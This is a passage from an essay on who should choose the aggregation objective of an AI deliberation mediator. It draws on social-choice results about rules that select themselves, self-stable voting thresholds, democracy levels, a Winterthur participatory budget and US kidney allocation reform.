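Developers can base their claim to choose the objective on expertise. They know that language models write nearly identical statements, that some voting rules then split the vote, and how badly a rule can fail when it counts predicted ballots. A council that picked a rule because it liked the name could easily choose badly.

But we can know how each rule behaves without knowing whether a majority of 52 should get its way. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) compares the organisations that run deliberative processes to suppliers of election systems. Few people think a voting-machine company is entitled to decide whether a country has proportional representation. The town also can't vote out the researchers who develop a mediator, however sincere they are, and developers have interests of their own. Palomo Hernández suggests that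 a mediator with an attractive public purpose works as marketing for Google, because people who see AI as beneficial are less likely to demand regulation.

An elected council that commissions the process has a mandate. It pays for the mediator and will have to defend whatever it does with the statement. But a consultation is partly meant to be a check on the council. If councillors want to keep the 30 mph limit and have a rough idea of what residents think, they can look for a rule that will produce the answer they want. A company that commissions a process, as Anthropic did, has legal control of its product but no mandate from the public.

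Participants can claim the right to choose the objective on the basis of consent. Tessler and colleagues say that if AI is used to negotiate a shared text, the parties would have to agree to its use beforehand, and this requirement could easily be extended to its objective. Their consent gives them a strong reason to accept the result, but it gives other people little reason to. If members of a motoring club make up most of the participants, letting participants choose the objective allows the club to decide how opinions are combined as well as contribute most of them. Many participants will also not know how the objectives differ until they see the results, and by then they will have a reason to prefer one.

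The case for letting everyone affected choose the objective rests on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that shape their lives. Palomo Hernández applies this principle to the design of political technology, which affects people who never use it. Ovadya and colleagues think an organisation has a stronger moral reason to give up power over a decision when the decision benefits or harms outsiders, those people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. A speed limit on the only road to a school probably meets all three conditions.

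The political philosopher Robert Goodin has pointed out a difficulty with this principle. Who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, so we can't identify the affected people first and then let them decide. The difficulty is worse for a mediator's objective than for a speed limit, because the council may use the same mediator for housing next year and another council may buy it the year after. Taken strictly, the principle would give almost everyone a vote on the objective, though few of them have heard of the question.

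Legislatures have the authority of law and represent people who never take part in consultations. They already write the rules for elections, so writing rules for an official mediator would be nothing new. But their members won their seats under the existing rules and may want to protect those rules. Laws also take a long time to pass. Ovadya and colleagues call government action "crucial" but insufficient, because companies can act faster and know more about their systems, and because AI development crosses borders. They add that companies could try out democratic methods that governments later adopt. This is plausible, but a company can drop such an experiment whenever it becomes inconvenient.

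As the statement becomes more binding, people who did not take part have a stronger claim to a say in the objective, and leaving the choice to a supplier becomes harder to justify. Different groups can also have claims to different parts of the decision. A legislature could rule out objectives that ignore minorities, a council could propose one of the rest, and participants could accept or reject it after the developers had explained what each objective would tend to produce.

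### Choosing a rule needs a rule

If the council lets residents vote on the objective, it needs a rule for counting that vote. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem when they asked "How is the rule itself chosen?" in a 1962 passage on constitutions.

AI developers face this question too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a constitution for a language model replaces many individual ratings with a few principles, but somebody still has to decide whose principles to include and which prevail when they conflict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same problem as recurring "one level up". *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) studies formal methods for selecting a voting rule and proposes one that relies on consistency. Such a method can be useful, but a group would first have to agree that it wants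 consistency.

Two competing rules can each select themselves, so self-selection may not show which is better. In the example of the hundred people, suppose everyone knows that counting approvals would select S1 and that bridging would select S2, and approves of a rule if they approve of the statement it would select. If they decide between the rules by counting approvals, counting approvals wins by 52 to 50. If they decide by the lowest approval rate in any group, bridging wins by 50 percent to zero.

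Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give a neater case, in which 19 people rank four options.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | b | a | c | d |
| 5 | c | a | b | d |
| 6 | d | b | a | c |

Plurality selects d, which has the most first places. A run-off between the top two selects c, which beats d by 13 to 6. The Borda count selects a. Option b beats each of the others head to head, so the Schulze method selects b. Each option therefore wins under one of the four rules. If people care only about the outcome, they will rank the rules as they rank the options, and each rule will select itself when used to choose among the rules.

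A rule can easily pass this test once, but very few rules pass it every time. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) considers rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that everybody ranks first. It calls a rule universally self-selective if the rule chooses itself whatever people's preferences are and whichever other rules it competes with. Among the rules considered, the only universally self-selective ones are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite always wins.

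An example from Koray and Slinko shows how an ordinary voting rule can fail to select itself. Two people rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. The Borda count selects b, by 9 points to 8 for a. Suppose the three then use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count itself and the rule "the first person decides", which would select a. Two of the three prefer a to b, so the second rule wins and the first person becomes a dictator.

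Koray and Slinko think universal self-selectivity is too strong a requirement, because a rule has to compete with ridiculous rivals that no society would consider. They prove that some rules other than dictatorships can be self-selective if a constitution first excludes inefficient rules, which may pick one option even though everyone prefers another. This makes the theorem less alarming, but it requires a constitution, whose writers have to decide which rules are too ridiculous to include.

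### When majority rule votes itself out

Barberà and Jackson (2000) propose a weaker requirement in *Choosing How to Choose*. They consider voting rules for choosing between the status quo and a change, which differ only in how many votes a change needs. A rule is self-stable if no alternative rule has enough supporters to replace it under the existing rule's own threshold. The existing rule can therefore survive without beating every alternative in a vote.

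Suppose five residents form a committee that decides on changes to their street by majority vote. Three of them would rather require four votes out of five, and two want to keep majority rule. Three votes are enough to change the rule, so the committee adopts the four-fifths requirement. Restoring majority rule would now take four votes. If one of the three later regrets the change, three of the five members will want majority rule back but be unable to restore it.

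The three could prefer to require four votes without plotting anything. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of favouring any proposed change, while the other two members have chances of 62.5 percent and 81 percent. (This is the mirror image of an example in Barberà and Jackson.) When exactly three of the five favour a change, the two enthusiasts will usually be among them, so each of the others has slightly less than an even chance, about 49.7 percent, of favouring it. The three would therefore be a little better off if changes with only three supporters failed.

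In Barberà and Jackson's original version, the last two residents are unusually reluctant to change things, and no rule lasts. Under majority rule, the other three have enough votes to lower the number of votes needed for a change from three to two. But the two reluctant residents then have enough votes to raise it back to three, so the committee can switch between the two rules forever. Majority rule is stable when all five residents are equally likely to want changes, however likely that is.

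A self-stable rule therefore suits the mix of people who live under it, but that doesn't make it fair to them. Barberà and Jackson say they aren't trying to establish which constitutions are better. Their results also concern only how many votes a change needs, so they can't help a council choose between bridging and the Schulze method. But the committee's predicament could easily arise with a mediator. If participants may change the mediator's objective only through the mediator itself, the current objective determines which reforms are possible.

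The usual remedy is a separate rule for amendments. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is always self-stable. However, unanimity lets one member block any reform. An amendment rule that is too weak makes reform too easy. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote for certain school bonds, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 percent that year with 53.4 percent of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a bond under either threshold.

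### Ways to stop the regress

People may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know how it will affect them. Buchanan and Tullock dealt with the regress mainly by relying on full consent, which this uncertainty makes more likely. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae argued that a person who doesn't know which side they will be on should want majority rule. If five people each have an even chance of favouring a change, and three votes are enough to pass it, each person has a 69 percent chance of getting their way. Requiring four votes lowers that chance to 62.5 percent, and requiring all five lowers it to 53 percent.

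This uncertainty can be real, unlike the uncertainty behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. A council could fix its mediator's objective in January without knowing what it will consult on in June. But Rae treats every defeat as equally bad, whether a person loses a parking space or the only safe route to school. People are also rarely as uncertain as Rae assumes. Residents without cars can guess in January that they will be outvoted in June. Barberà and Jackson add that a rule chosen in ignorance is only a starting point, which people will replace once they learn where they stand, unless it happens to be self-stable.

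A more practical reply is to let someone choose provisionally. The council could adopt a rule for two years, publish it, and give residents a right to revise it. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to make their choices explicit partly so that people can question and revise them later. On this view, the developers of the Habermas Machine did nothing wrong by picking the Schulze method, since they needed some rule before anyone could try the system, but it would be wrong to keep using it for public decisions after people had asked for a different rule.

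A right to revise is little use if the provisional rule also governs its own revision, as the example of the five residents shows. An expiry date helps. If the four-fifths rule lapses after two years unless the committee renews it, its supporters have to find the votes to keep it. Somebody still has to decide what applies after it lapses and how many votes a renewal needs, but these decisions are smaller and easier to correct than choosing a rule for good.

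The remaining reply accepts that some starting point has to be set without a legitimate procedure for choosing it. No vote decides who belongs to the first electorate, and every democratic constitution was begun by people who had no authority under it. If a rule were legitimate only when a legitimate rule had selected it, no rule could be legitimate. So the fact that a company chose an AI mediator's first objective can't be a decisive objection to the mediator.

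This seems right to me, but it shows only that somebody may start without prior authorisation, not that they may keep control afterwards. A default that any council can replace in an afternoon is much easier to defend than one that only the supplier can change, even if the two rules are identical and the same company wrote both.

### How much of the choice have people been given?

Ovadya and colleagues' "democracy levels" measure how much power an organisation has handed over in some area of decision.

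| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The organisation alone |
| L1 | The organisation, after hearing the results of a democratic process |
| L2 | A democratic process, unless the organisation amends or vetoes the result by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | A democratic process, whose result is binding |
| L4 | As L3, and binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions |
| L5 | Democratic bodies, which also decide when and how such processes run |

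They place Collective Constitutional AI at the step from L0 to L1 because the process informed Anthropic but didn't bind it. Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released. If the company had set in advance its criteria for editing and accepting the results, the process could have reached L2. A binding promise to adopt the results would have made it L3.

The choice of objective belongs mainly to L5, because it is a decision about how a democratic process runs. A company could therefore bind itself to the result of a public vote, at L3 or L4, and still decide alone whether that vote rewards majorities or bridging. The levels are based on who has final say over the result, so they don't make this easy to see. To be candid, a company could report two levels, one for the decision and one for the rule used to reach it.

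A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a badly made decision, so they also assess, among other things, whether a process is representative, informed and hard to manipulate. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, is at L4 because its rulings bind the company, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only advise.

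*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a committee of 38 residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, who went further than most people in shaping an algorithm. The committee distributed a foundation's money to local cultural projects. It didn't use an AI mediator, but it similarly had to turn many judgements into one result. It used a version of the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter the same amount of virtual money and funds a project when its supporters can cover the cost between them. Cities in Poland and Switzerland have used the method to divide public budgets.

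The residents defined eight aims for the funding, called "impact fields", and voted online on how much each should weigh. Small groups then judged proposals against these aims. Proposals could receive virtual money from each field's budget as well as from individual voters. The committee funded 43 of the 121 proposals, for a total of 378,901 Swiss francs. The residents could see a "receipt" for each funded proposal, showing how much of its support came from individual votes and how much from each field.

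The residents set part of the objective, because changing the weights could change which projects won. The foundation and the researchers set the rest, including the commitment to proportional shares. This division seems sensible because people who have never studied voting rules can still have a clear opinion about whether a cultural fund should give more priority to newcomers or to tradition, and the receipts let them check how their opinion affected the result. A town could do something similar with a mediator by asking residents how much weight to give to total support and how much to give to support within every group, though residents would need to see worked examples first.

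### The kidney precedent

The reform of US kidney allocation is a longer and more consequential case of the public arguing over what an algorithm should aim for. People objected that the old formula might disadvantage older patients, that it might overlook urgent cases and, as Tessler and colleagues report, that it might treat some demographic groups unfairly.

Public consultations invited everyone affected to comment, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the new formula. David Robinson, a scholar who studied the process, concludes that "People were heard" and credits experts, patients and advocates with balancing hard trade-offs.

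Several of the five claimants had a part in this case. Congress had provided for a national transplant network in 1984 but let the network choose the formula. Specialists could predict the effects of each version of the formula, and patients could say what those effects would mean for them. The affected people commented but did not have the final vote, so the case is a better precedent for consulting everyone than for giving them the decision. The praise is also evidence of perceived acceptance, though it is stronger evidence when it comes from people who had objected for years.

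The kidney case is harder to copy for two reasons. First, its participants largely shared the purpose of doing the most good with too few kidneys without treating anyone unfairly. They could also check a proposed formula against data on survival and waiting times, whereas people who disagree about whether majorities should prevail have no such data. Second, the reform took 20 years. A town that wants a statement on its speed limit by the autumn can't spend that long choosing a voting rule, but it could adopt one that a slower public process had already examined for many towns.
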